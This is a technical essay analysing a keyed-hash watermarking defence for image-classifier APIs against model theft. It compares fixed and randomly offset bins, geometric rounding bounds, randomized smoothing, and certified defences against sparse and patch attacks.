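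Real images crowd together, so the percentages in the table are only a guide. MNIST digits are scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and the rest of the image is black. With q = 4, the outermost ring contains 24 of the 49 squares, and most of these are usually black. With r = 2, a black square is 64 levels away from its only edge. If 20 squares contained ink and their averages were uniformly distributed, the chance of being safe from a one-level change would be 62% instead of 31%.

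Neighbouring squares in a photograph tend to have similar averages, which can help or hurt. An evenly lit wall gives many squares with nearly the same average, so they are either all safe or all in danger. A sky that fades from 80 on the left to 50 on the right is almost certain to cause trouble, because the averages fall in steps of 5 across seven squares, which puts one square in every row within 2.5 levels of the edge at 64. The owner therefore has to count, in real data, how often natural images come close to an edge, and Szyller and colleagues report no such count.

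### What stability costs in cells

To make images safer, the owner has to remove edges, which merges cells. In the model, the chance that an image is safe depends almost entirely on the total number of edges, p(2^r − 1), so q = 7 with two bits (48 edges) and q = 4 with one bit (49 edges) give the same percentages. The number of possible outputs is 2^(rp). For a given number of outputs, using one bit per average requires the fewest edges. Sixteen squares at one bit and four squares at four bits both allow 65,536 outputs, but the first has 16 edges and the second has 60. An image is safe against a change of four levels 60% of the time with the first and 8% with the second.

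Small squares with one bit each are more sensitive to a change in a single pixel. On MNIST, few 7-by-7 squares contain enough ink to average 128 or more, so most of the 65,536 possible outputs would hardly ever occur.

The most stable two-bit setting in the table, q = 14, leaves so few cells that many keys would produce no watermark. M reduces an image to four numbers between 0 and 3, which gives only 4^4 = 256 cells. If the owner marks 0.5% of cells, the hash selects none of them with probability 0.995^256, or 28%, and those keys would produce no watermark for any client. Another 36% of keys would mark exactly one cell.

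An owner could discard any key that marks nothing and draw another, but the share of queries that get false answers would still depend on which cells were marked. If ρ is the marking rate and s is the fraction of all queries that fall into a given cell, the share of marked queries has mean ρ and variance ρ(1 − ρ) times the sum of s² over all cells. With 256 equally popular cells and ρ = 0.5%, the standard deviation is 0.44%, nearly as large as the rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate would take about 20,000 equally popular cells.

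Inputs are also spread unevenly across cells. The average pixel in MNIST has a value of about 33, so the average over one quarter of an image probably falls in the bottom bin, below 64, most of the time. A large share of all digits would then fall in the cell whose four numbers are all zero. If that share is half, the API would give false answers to half of its honest customers' queries under one key in 200. Under the other 199, it would mark about 0.25% of queries on average, half of what the owner planned.

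Having so few cells also makes the marks easy to find. A thief who knows the true label of one image in each cell needs at most 256 queries to learn which cells are marked, and can then leave them out of the training set.

### How many cells meet at one point

If edges are unavoidable, we can still ask how many cells meet at them. *The Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) treats a rounding rule as a division of space into cells, where each cell contains all the points that the rule sends to one value. It calls a division (k, ε)-secluded if a cube that extends ε in every direction from its centre touches at most k cells, wherever the centre is. For M, each point is a list of averages, so q = 4 gives d = 49 dimensions, and lengths are measured in bin widths.

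M's bins form an ordinary grid. Four cells meet at each corner of a grid in the plane, and 2^d meet in d dimensions. Tiny changes to an image whose 49 averages are all next to a bin edge can therefore put it in any of 2^49 cells.

Shifting every second row of a square grid by half a square, as in a brick wall, reduces the number of squares that can meet at a point from four to three. A small square that reaches 1/4 of a side from its center in every direction also touches at most three. In three dimensions, shifting by thirds gives at most four cells within a reach of 1/6. Vander Woude and colleagues prove that in every dimension d, some arrangement of unit cubes has at most d + 1 cells within a reach of 1/(2d) of any point. With 49 averages and bins 64 levels wide, shifts of up to 0.65 levels in each average can therefore reach at most 50 cells.

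They also prove that if the volume of the cells is limited, every arrangement has a point with at least d + 1 cells within reach, however small the reach. Without the limit, the cells could be nested shells around a point, whose volumes grow without limit but of which at most two meet anywhere. The proof relies mainly on a classical theorem usually named after Sperner or after Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz. It states that if a cube is coloured so that no colour appears on two opposite faces, at least d + 1 colours meet at some point. The theorem applies to cells that are small compared with the cube, because they cannot stretch from one face to the opposite one. It also applies to any mapping of 49 averages that never gives the same value to two images when some square is black in one and white in the other. Such a mapping must therefore have a point where 50 cells meet, which is a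 stronger result than the edge between two cells that the chain of small steps proves.

The number of cells that must meet at some point depends on what one assumes about the cells. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) shows that if open sets cover the surface of a sphere with d dimensions, and each set fits inside an open hemisphere, then at least d + 1 of them share a point. An earlier theorem assumed only that no set contains two opposite points, and guaranteed just over half as many.

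A larger reach takes in far more cells. *Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) proves that if no cell has a volume above 1, some point has at least (1 + 2ε)^d cells within reach ε. The proof thickens every cell by ε on all sides, which multiplies its volume by at least (1 + 2ε)^d, by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. Inside a very large box, the total volume of the thickened cells is then at least that many times the volume of the box, apart from a small correction at its border, so some point must lie in at least that many of them. That point is within ε of each of the corresponding original cells.

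With 49 averages and a reach of 8 levels, which is an eighth of a bin, the bound is 1.25^49, or about 56,000 cells. This is only a guide here, because the bound is for endless space and M's averages fill a block only four bins wide in each direction. An arrangement limited to 50 cells cannot have a reach above 3.7 levels. The same work constructs intermediate divisions, including one that allows a reach of 4.6 levels with at most 8^7, or about 2.1 million, cells. In *Replicability in Learning*, Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues later constructed a division for every number of cells from d + 1 to 2^d, with a reach within a logarithmic factor of the upper bound. For a reach of up to 1/(2d), *Neighborhood Variants of the KKM Lemma, Lebesgue Covering Theorem, and Sperner's Lemma* (2023) confirms that the minimum number of cells is exactly d + 1.

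These results come from the study of replicable learning, where two runs of an algorithm on fresh data should give the same answer. The standard example is estimating the biases of d coins to within ε. No algorithm can give a single consistent answer for every set of coins, but Dixon and colleagues describe one that gives at most d + 1 different answers across runs, and they prove that d answers are too few. Their algorithm estimates each bias to within ε/(2d) and rounds the result with the brick-like cells. The extra precision requires on the order of d³/ε² tosses in total, and Vander Woude and colleagues conclude from their bound that better cells could not reduce this much. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, have since found an algorithm that needs only about d²/ε² tosses, and proved that no algorithm with d + 1 answers can do substantially better.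 That is still about d times the d/ε² tosses needed by an algorithm that may give a different answer on every run.

The brick-like cells would improve a keyed hash little. Any one of 50 good answers may be enough for a learner, but the hash makes an unrelated decision for each of the 50 cells. At a marking rate of 0.426%, all 50 cells around such a point are unmarked 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, an unmarked neighbour exposes the mark, as under the plain hash.

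Stacking the cubes like bricks doesn't move images away from edges either. Whether an average can leave its cube depends only on its distance to that cube's faces, not on how the neighbouring cubes are stacked. In any arrangement of cubes 64 levels wide, a randomly placed point has all 49 coordinates at least one level from a face about 21% of the time.

Cells with less surface for their volume leave fewer points near an edge. A ball has the least surface, but balls leave gaps. Dunkelman and colleagues describe a construction by Kindler, O'Donnell, Rao and Wigderson whose cells fill space without gaps. The cells' surface grows only like √d in d dimensions, as a ball's does, whereas a cube's grows like d. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) uses this construction for rounding. With the cells placed at random, two points at a small L2 distance t get the same value with probability 1 − O(t),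 in any number of dimensions. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) builds a similar rounding rule from tilings with small surface area, which it shifts and rotates at random. As in Buffon's needle problem, the chance that the segment between two nearby points crosses a cell edge then grows with the segment's length.

With 49 averages, the special cells would gain little over randomly placed cubes. Shifting every average by s bin widths crosses an expected 49s cube faces. The same shift has L2 length 7s, and the guarantee for the special cells multiplies that length by 2π, giving about 44s. The advantage becomes large only with thousands of averages.

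### Refusing to decide near an edge

If the trouble occurs near edges, the API might decline to decide there. Leino and colleagues do this for classifiers by adding an "abstain" output and requiring that any two points within ε of each other get the same label unless at least one gets "abstain". Their network bounds how fast each class's score can change and abstains when another class could have the highest score within ε. On MNIST, with pixels scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it classified 63% of digits correctly and certified those answers against L2 changes of up to 1.58.

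The definition works because it counts "abstain" as agreeing with every label. The chain argument still applies to the three outputs, and somewhere along any chain a label changes to an abstention. This can be a good tradeoff for a classifier, because training can push the abstaining regions into parts of the space where few real images lie, and users can at least tell when they haven't been given an answer.

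A watermarking API must treat every image as either marked or unmarked. If it treats all images in a strip along the bin edges as unmarked, the border between marked and unmarked images moves inward by the width of the strip, and the thief's comparison still works at the new border. Marking every image in the strip instead would give most honest customers false answers.

The API could instead refuse to label some images. To guarantee that two images within e levels of each other never get opposite decisions, it has to refuse whenever an average is within e/2 of an edge. In the uniform model with q = 4 and r = 2, it would refuse 44% of images for e = 1 and 90% for e = 4. With q = 14 it would refuse only 5% and 17%, but only 256 cells would remain.

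The owner could cut the refusals sharply by refusing only where a marked cell borders an unmarked one. Around a single edge, that happens about 1% of the time. But the thief would then learn from every refusal that a marked cell lies next to the image, which the mapping should hide.

### Remembering earlier queries

The chain argument assumes that the output depends on the image alone, so it doesn't apply to a system that also keeps a record of earlier inputs. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) develops the best-known method of this kind, which turns fingerprints and other noisy readings into cryptographic keys. The first reading produces a random-looking string and some helper data, which need not be secret. A later reading, combined with the helper data, yields exactly the same string if it is close enough to the first. The paper gives constructions for several measures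 of closeness, including the number of differing symbols and the number of insertions and deletions.

Dunkelman and colleagues ask how little helper data rounding needs. For numbers on a line, one bit is enough. Their method rounds the first number to the nearest integer and records whether that integer is even or odd. It then rounds any later number to the nearest integer with the same parity. If the first reading is 0.49999, it becomes 0 and the record is "even", so a second reading of 0.50001 also becomes 0 instead of 1. The method tolerates any difference below one half.

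Applied to M with r = 2, this would take one bit per average, or 49 bits for 49 averages. A square with an average of 70 is in bin 1, so the record is "odd". A copy seven levels darker has an average of 63, which would normally fall in bin 0, but the nearest odd bin is still 1. Any shift of less than 32 levels gives the same result, wherever in its bin the average started. Dunkelman and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, log2(d + 1) bits are necessary and sufficient for some positive tolerance. That rounds up to 6 bits here, but the tolerance is then much smaller.

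A fingerprint system can find the right record because the employee states a name, but an image that arrives at an API has no name on it. Clients could send back the helper data themselves, but a thief would leave it out. The API would therefore have to search its past queries for one that resembles the new image, including queries from other clients, since two thieves could otherwise compare results. Storing 49 one-byte averages per query for a million clients with 25,600 queries each would take about 1.3 terabytes, which is affordable. Searching 25 billion records for a near match at every query is harder, and systems that match on many hashes at once try to make this easier.

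Every later copy within the tolerance of a recorded query gets the same decision as that query, but two later copies that are close to each other aren't guaranteed the same decision. Suppose the tolerance is 32 levels and the thief wants to test an image b. The thief first sends a copy of b that is 31 levels brighter, then b itself, then a copy of b that is 2 levels darker. The API matches b to the first query and gives it the same decision. The third image is 33 levels from the first, which is beyond the tolerance. If the API makes a new decision for it, b and an almost identical copy can get different answers, just as they could at a bin edge. If the API matches it to b instead, the thief can repeat the process and carry an "unmarked" decision from any starting image to any other in nine steps of at most 31 levels.

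## Bins with random offsets and the certificates they give

For some images, the certificate for a mask and fixed bins covers no change at all. Szyller and colleagues nevertheless call the masking-and-binning function a certified defence, citing *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Cohen and colleagues use a different method, without a mask or bins. They certify a classifier by adding random noise to an image many times and taking a majority vote. Averaging over small squares appears only once in their paper, in an appendix, as a step in a proof about image resolution.

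In the 2021 version of *DAWN*, Szyller and colleagues cite the same paper at the same point, but they no longer describe the function there as certified, and they leave out q and r. They also write that the marking decision "must be smoothened", and the similar wording may have led to the citation.

A more closely related paper, *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021), gives a certificate for a classifier that sees only binned pixels, with random bin edges. Part of the proof also works for a hash.

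### A majority vote over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier, usually a neural network. To label an image x, they add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, run the network on the result, and repeat this with fresh noise. The final answer is the most frequent label. This works because a noisy copy of x could almost as easily have come from a nearby image x + δ, so the network must give each label at a similar rate for both images.

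To get a radius from this, let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy of x the winning label. Many networks could have the same p, and Cohen and colleagues look for the one that loses the most votes when the image moves from x to x + δ. They prove that it has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that network, the winning label's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. With two classes, the label therefore stays the same as long as

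‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With noise of 128 levels per pixel, the radius is 164 levels when p = 0.9 and 298 levels when p = 0.99. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any larger change there is some network with the same p whose vote would change.

For a large network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies per image for a certificate that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They classified 49% of a sample of ImageNet images correctly with a certified L2 radius of 0.5 (127 levels), and 12% with a radius of 3. No other certified defence worked at that scale in 2019. Those figures are now dated, but *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) still presents smoothing as a certified technique that scales to datasets like ImageNet.

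Ahmadi and colleagues treat adding noise and discretising the input as two separate ways to weaken an attacker. Discretising means rounding pixels to a few values, which leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from. Masking and binning is a kind of discretisation, so Szyller and colleagues cite a noise method to support a rounding method.

Where the two methods overlap, the noise gives the owner no further benefit. In the appendix on resolution, Cohen and colleagues average every 2-by-2 block of pixels and smooth a classifier that takes only the averages as input. They prove that the smoothed classifier tolerates an L2 change twice as large on the full image as on the small one. The same factor appeared as q in the L2 condition for averaging masks, ε < q·d.

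They also prove that smoothing leaves a linear two-class classifier unchanged, and that the certificate equals the input's distance from the boundary. A single bin edge in one square is such a classifier. Take a 4-by-4 square with an average of 70 and one-bit bins, whose only edge is at 128. The margin is 58, so the square tolerates an L2 change of up to 4 × 58 = 232 levels. Noise of 128 levels per pixel gives the average a standard deviation of 32, so 96.5% of noisy copies stay below the edge. The smoothing formula then gives 128 × Φ⁻¹(0.965), which is also 232. The owner can calculate this number from the margin without adding noise.

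A smoothed classifier still has boundaries between its labels, as any useful mapping must. Near a boundary the vote is close, and the procedure abstains instead of guessing. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the procedure to abstain by pushing an image to a place where the vote is nearly tied.

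### Bins whose edges are random

Levine and Feizi randomize the bin edges instead of adding noise to the pixels. For each pixel, they draw a random offset s between 0 and the bin width w and put bin edges at s, s + w, s + 2w and so on. They replace the pixel's value with the midpoint of its bin and pass the result to the network. They repeat this for many draws of the offsets and take a vote over the network's outputs.

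Suppose the bins are 64 levels wide and an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 110. The network's input changes only if a bin edge falls between the two values. The edges are 64 levels apart and every offset is equally likely, so this happens with probability 10/64. In general, with bins of width w, an edge falls between the old and new values with probability |change|/w, as long as the change is smaller than w.

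For a whole image, the probability that at least one pixel changes bins is at most the sum of the individual pixels' probabilities, which is the L1 norm of δ divided by w. If no pixel changes bins, the network receives the same input and returns the same label. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most ‖δ‖₁/w.

A change to the input can lower the winner's share of the votes by at most L1/w and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, where L1 is the total size of the change and w is the bin width. The label is therefore certified not to change while L1 is less than half the winner's lead times w. For example, if the bins are 255 levels wide and the winner has 80% of the votes to the runner-up's 15%, no change totaling less than 83 levels over the whole image can alter the label.

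The bins can be wider than the whole range of pixel values. In the experiments with the most noise they are about 12 times as wide, and for 92% of offsets no bin edge falls within a pixel's range. The network then receives the same mid-grey whatever the pixel's value, much as if the pixel had been hidden.

#### Removing the randomness

The sum of the pixel probabilities is a valid upper limit even when the pixels' offsets depend on one another. Levine and Feizi use this to make the method deterministic. They choose one shift per pixel in advance and use the same shifts for every image. For each image, they vary only a single base offset, add it to every shift, and wrap the result around at w. The proof requires only that each pixel's offset be evenly distributed on its own, which is still true here.

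Pixels in a digital image have integer values, so only a limited number of base offsets matter. If the bins are as wide as the pixel range, that number is 255. Levine and Feizi run the network once for each offset and count the votes exactly. If each pixel had an independent offset, a 28-by-28 image would have 255^784 combinations.

They could not have done this with additive noise, as their small example shows. An image has two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier returns yes if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The difference is 0.6 for the image (0.8, 0.2) and 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4). Adding the same random number to both pixels doesn't change the difference, so every noisy copy of the first image gets a yes and every noisy copy of the second gets a no. The share of yes votes drops from 100% to 0%, although the two images are only 0.4 apart in L1. For uniform noise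 with a range of 1, the certificate would have limited the drop to 40 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi compare their deterministic method with the best earlier L1 certificates, which use uniform additive noise. The figures below give the share of test images that each method both classifies correctly and certifies, with the better of two training recipes in each case:

| Certified L1 radius | In grey levels | Random bin edges, deterministic | Uniform additive noise |
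|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 72.3% | 71.1% |
| 1 | 255 | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 510 | 51.3% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 36.5% | 27.1% |

The largest radius, 1,020 levels, allows an average change of only a third of a level for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier that reaches 36.5% at this radius classifies only 55% of unaltered images correctly.

The certificates are exact, whereas those for additive noise hold with 99.9% probability. They also take less computation. With the widest bins, the deterministic method needs about 3,100 runs of the network per image instead of 100,000, and takes 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. Redrawing the fixed list of shifts changed the certified accuracies by no more than 0.65 percentage points. In Levine and Feizi's tests on 500 ImageNet images, their method did better than additive noise at all three noise levels, although exact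 counting helped less than on CIFAR-10.

### Secret offsets for a keyed hash

Levine and Feizi do not discuss hashing, but the first half of their proof applies to it directly. Let the owner give each q-by-q square its own secret offset s, drawn evenly between 0 and w, and compute

bin number = floor((a + s) / w),

where a is the square's average as before. The owner can derive the offsets from the key, for example by hashing the number of each square, so there is nothing more to store. They stay the same for every query, and a repeated query still gets the same answer.

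Take an image x and a change δ, both chosen without any knowledge of the offsets. If δ moves a square's average by t levels, an edge falls between the old and the new average with probability t/w. As before, t is at most the L1 size of the change inside that square divided by q². Adding this up over all the squares gives

probability that M(x + δ) ≠ M(x) ≤ L1 / (q² × w).

With q = 4 and w = 64, the denominator is 1,024, so changing one pixel by a single level alters the output with probability 1/1,024. Changing one pixel by 64 levels moves one average by 4 levels and alters the output with probability 4/64, or 1/16.

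This limit is the same for every image, unlike with fixed bins. An attacker who doesn't know the offsets can no longer prepare a flat grey image that sits on a bin edge.

The limit is exact when only one square changes. When several do, it is too pessimistic, because it counts a key twice if the key puts an edge in the way in two squares. For changes to a 28-by-28 image, with independent offsets:

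| Change | L1 | Upper limit | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 64 | 64 | 6% | 6% |
| One pixel by 200 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| A 4-by-4 patch by 50, all in one square | 800 | 78% | 78% |
| The same patch, split equally over four squares | 800 | 78% | 58% |
| All 784 pixels by 1 | 784 | 77% | 54% |

Random offsets work well against changes to a few pixels. Suppose the thief in the MNIST-5L case sends one near copy of every image, with a single pixel changed by 64 levels. This exposes about 7 of the 109 marked images and leaves 102, more than the 55 the owner's proof needs. With the plain hash, the same copies would have exposed nearly all 109.

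Changes spread over the whole image are harder to withstand. Brightening every pixel by one level crosses a bin edge 54% of the time, so one such copy of every image exposes about 58 marked images and leaves 51, too few for the proof. Fixed bins did slightly better in the simple model with evenly spread averages, where the same change crossed an edge 44% of the time. Two-bit fixed bins have three edges, whereas a randomly shifted grid puts four in the range, and one of them can lie right beside the value of a black square.

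The owner can repair this part by keeping only three edges, at 32 + s, 96 + s and 160 + s. No stretch of levels is more likely to contain an edge than before, so the upper limit still holds. M has four bins per square again, and no edge falls below 32, so a shift of less than 32 levels can't change the bins of the black squares around a digit. If 20 squares contain ink and their averages are evenly spread, brightening the image by one level moves at least one of those averages across an edge 21% of the time.

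That still doesn't stop a thief who brightens the picture a little more. A shift of four levels, which few people would notice, crosses an edge 62% of the time. If the thief makes one such copy of every image, about 42 of the 109 marks remain. Wider bins or larger squares would help, but would leave fewer cells, as described earlier.

### What a client can learn about the offsets

The 1/16 is a probability over keys. For a given image and a given one-pixel change of 64 levels, one key in 16 puts a bin edge between the two versions. Once the owner has drawn the key, whether an edge separates them is fixed for every query.

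The calculation also assumes that the thief chooses the change before learning anything about the offsets. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same order in their measure of robustness, which takes the worst change for each input and averages over random draws made afterward. A prediction API reverses this order, since the owner draws the offsets once and the thief then sends thousands of queries. The first comparison meets the assumption, but the thief can learn something from each answer and use it in the next query.

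A thief could recover the offsets by finding an image with a false label and brightening a single 4-by-4 square of it, step by step. About one image in 235 carries a false label, so a thief who knows the true labels of a few hundred images will probably find one. The API keeps returning the false label while the square's average stays in its bin. Once the average crosses an edge, the image moves to a new cell and the true label almost always comes back, provided the small change doesn't alter the classifier's own prediction.

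The sum of the 16 pixels can be at any of 1,024 distances from the next bin edge, so a binary search finds that edge in 10 queries. The bin edges for each square are 64 levels apart, so finding one gives the thief the rest. Repeating this for all 49 squares takes 490 queries. If a square is too bright for this, the thief can darken it instead.

From then on, the thief can compute which square's average lies closest to a bin edge in any new image and push it across. If the averages are evenly spread over their bins, the smallest of the 49 margins is about 0.64 levels on average, so a total change of about 10 grey levels is enough. This targeted change alters the output every time, whereas a random change of the same size would do so about once in 100 tries. One near copy per image then exposes 99.6% of the marks, as under the plain hash. The 490 extra queries add about 1% to the 51,200 that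 the comparison attack already needs.

Changing the offsets every week or giving each client different ones would make the thief's knowledge useless, but it would also break the rule that the same query always gets the same answer.

### Why a vote protects a label better than a hash

Levine and Feizi's certificate for their classifier covers every change within the radius, no matter what the attacker knows about the system. They run the network with every base offset and count all the votes, so there is no secret random draw to discover.

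If a change moves an input across a bin edge for one offset in 16, each label's share of the votes changes by at most 1/16, so the classifier's label stays the same if the winner leads by more than 1/8. A hash with one secret set of offsets has no such margin, since a single changed bin number is enough to replace the decision.

The API could vote on the marking decision itself, using the method of Cohen and colleagues. It would add noise to the image, hash each noisy copy through M, and mark the image if most copies came out marked. This would remove most of the watermark. With q = 4, fixed two-bit bins and noise of 16 levels per pixel (about half the smallest amount that Cohen and colleagues use on CIFAR-10), only 15% of an image's noisy copies stay in its own cell on average in the simple model. The rest scatter over other cells, nearly all of them unmarked, so most copies of a marked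 image would usually come out unmarked.

A threshold other than one half avoids this problem. Suppose the API uses all 1,024 base offsets for a 4-by-4 mask and bins 64 levels wide. It hashes each list of bin numbers together with its base offset, and each hash gives a yes or no vote with equal probability. The number of yes votes averages 512, with a standard deviation of 16. If the API marks every image with about 555 or more yes votes, it marks roughly 0.4% of images. A change that totals L grey levels can alter the list for at most L of the base offsets, so it changes at most L votes. This bound is a certificate that holds whatever the thief has learned.

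The certificate is also very small. Marked images exceed the threshold by only about 5 votes on average, so the typical mark is certain to survive only changes totalling about 5 grey levels. If the thief changes one pixel by 64 levels, 64 of the votes are redrawn, and a marked image drops below the threshold about 40% of the time. With a single secret offset per square, the same change removes the mark about 6% of the time, at least until the thief works out the offsets.

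## Hiding pixels: certificates against sparse changes and patches

A changed pixel always shifts the average of its square, and random offsets only make it less likely that the shift crosses a bin edge. Another family of certified defences leaves pixels out of the computation. Researchers also call this masking, but it is quite different from the averaging mask that Szyller and colleagues propose.

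If four neighbouring pixels have the values 10, 20, 30 and 220, an averaging mask replaces them with their mean, 70, while an ablation mask replaces them with blanks. If an attacker changes the 220 to 20, the mean drops to 20, but the blanks stay the same. Averaging weakens every change, whereas an ablation mask completely removes changes to the pixels it covers and leaves other changes intact, so a defence that uses ablation has to try many masks.

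### Voting over copies with most pixels hidden

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, defend a classifier against L0 changes, where the attacker alters a limited number of pixels by any amount. They keep k randomly chosen pixels, blank out the others, and classify the result with a network. They repeat this with new random pixels and return the most frequent label, as Cohen and colleagues do with noisy copies of the image.

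A hidden pixel needs a different encoding from a black one, or the network cannot distinguish them. Levine and Feizi give the network two numbers per pixel, the brightness v on a scale from 0 to 1 and its complement 1 − v. Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0). Another method from the same year replaced hidden pixels with random values, which did not show the network which pixels were real, and its certificates on MNIST were half as large.

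The certificate comes from counting. Suppose an attacker changes s of the n pixels. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the k pixels to keep, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Of these, C(n − s, k) use only unchanged pixels. The chance that the kept pixels miss every changed one is therefore

C(n − s, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − s + 1)).

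When s is much smaller than n, the probability that the s kept pixels include none of the k changed ones is close to (1 − k/n)^s. If an attacker changes 9 pixels of an 8-by-8 image and the defence keeps 4, then 341,055 of the 635,376 possible choices of 4 pixels, or 53.7%, miss the changes.

When the kept pixels miss every change, the ablated copies of the original and altered images are identical, so the network gives both the same label. Δ is the chance that the kept pixels include at least one changed pixel, which is 1 minus the chance above. Each label's share of the vote can change by at most Δ, so a label with more than 50% + Δ of the vote keeps its majority. For MNIST with k = 45 and eight changed pixels, the kept pixels miss all the changes 62.2% of the time, so a label with more than 87.8% of the vote keeps its majority. With nine changed pixels, the threshold rises to 91.4%.

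Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate but also makes hits more likely. On MNIST, the voting classifier labels 32% of digits correctly with k = 5, 96.7% with k = 45 and 98.8% with k = 100. The median certificate is largest at k = 40 and k = 45, where it covers any change to 8 pixels, and falls to 4 pixels at k = 100. The median counts misclassified images as failures, so at least half of all test digits are both correctly labelled and certified for 8 pixels at those two settings. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gives a median certificate of 16 pixels and 61% accuracy, compared with 76% accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design.

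There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose the 45 pixels, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from 10,000 random copies, and their certificates hold with 95% confidence. When they attacked the MNIST classifier with an existing L0 method, it needed to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. The certificate may therefore understate the real tolerance, but by at most a factor of about four.

*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) refines the bound slightly and proves that no method can certify more pixels from the vote shares alone. For any larger change, some network with the same shares would return a different label or tie. The paper also extends the method to services that return several labels, where the certificate is at most one pixel short of the best possible. On ImageNet, the right label provably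 stayed among the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change any 5 pixels.

Doing better therefore takes some knowledge of the classifier or the data. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, replace the vote with a classifier built from boxes, each of which sets a range of values for every pixel. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and changing one pixel alters that number by at most one. The classifier has larger certificates than earlier methods over a wide range of attack sizes on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Binning without averaging also divides images into boxes, but these boxes touch, so changing one pixel can move an image from one to the next.

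### Keeping one band instead of scattered pixels

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can change many pixels by any amount, but only inside one small region. Kept pixels are less likely to overlap such a patch if they lie together than if they are chosen independently, so *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) keeps them together. In the 8-by-8 image, at least one of four scattered pixels falls inside a 3-by-3 patch 46.3% of the time. A 2-by-2 block that can wrap around the border has 64 possible positions and touches the patch in 16 of them, or 25%.

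Keeping one vertical band of pixels and hiding the rest gave the best results. A band b pixels wide touches a patch of width m in m + b − 1 positions. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, a band of 4 pixels touches a 5-by-5 patch in 8 of its 32 positions. The attacker can take at most 8 votes from the winning label and give at most 8 to another, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe.

There are only 32 copies, so the network can classify all of them without sampling, which makes the certificate exact. Levine and Feizi used it to certify 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against any 5-by-5 patch, compared with 30.3% for the only earlier certified defence.

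### Removing the evidence a patch can reach

The band method shows the network very little of the image at a time, and its accuracy on ImageNet falls to 44.6% even without an attack. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) lets the network process the whole image but limits the region that each internal feature depends on. In a standard ResNet-50 image network, each feature in the last layer depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch can influence most of them. *PatchGuard* reduces that region to 17 by 17 pixels.

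A patch can then corrupt only the features in one small window. If the patch is 32 pixels wide and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, the window is 6 features wide. Each feature contributes some evidence for each class. For every class, the defence deletes the window with the most evidence and adds up the rest.

Suppose the attacker uses the patch to raise the total for a wrong class. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence for that class, which holds at least as much as the patch, so the wrong class keeps no more than the evidence outside the patch. The attacker can also remove the right class's evidence inside the patch, and the defence will then delete a window outside the patch as well. If the right class still wins after both losses, for every position of the patch, the image is certified.

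### Two rounds of masks around any classifier

Restricting the features also lowers accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead uses ablation masks with an unmodified classifier. It first chooses square masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If masks of width m are placed t pixels apart, any patch up to m − t + 1 pixels wide fits inside at least one of them. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, six positions along each side are enough with 64-pixel masks, which makes 36 masks.

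The defence classifies the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose label differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and tries every possible second mask in turn. If the label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. If no label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

This always gives the right answer if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Some first mask covers the patch, and the result is identical to the clean image under that mask, so the right label appears in the first round and a wrong one cannot be unanimous. A wrong label can only come from a first mask that left some of the patch visible. One of the second masks then covers the patch and the right label appears, so the wrong label fails the test. If the right label is in the minority,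 it passes, because the first mask has already removed the patch and no second mask changes the answer.

The method certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. This is hard when a mask can hide the part of the image that matters. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of signs and none of the 651 speed-limit signs. A mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same. In one network, single masks near the border caused error rates of about 3%, while the four masks over the centre caused 50% to 59%.

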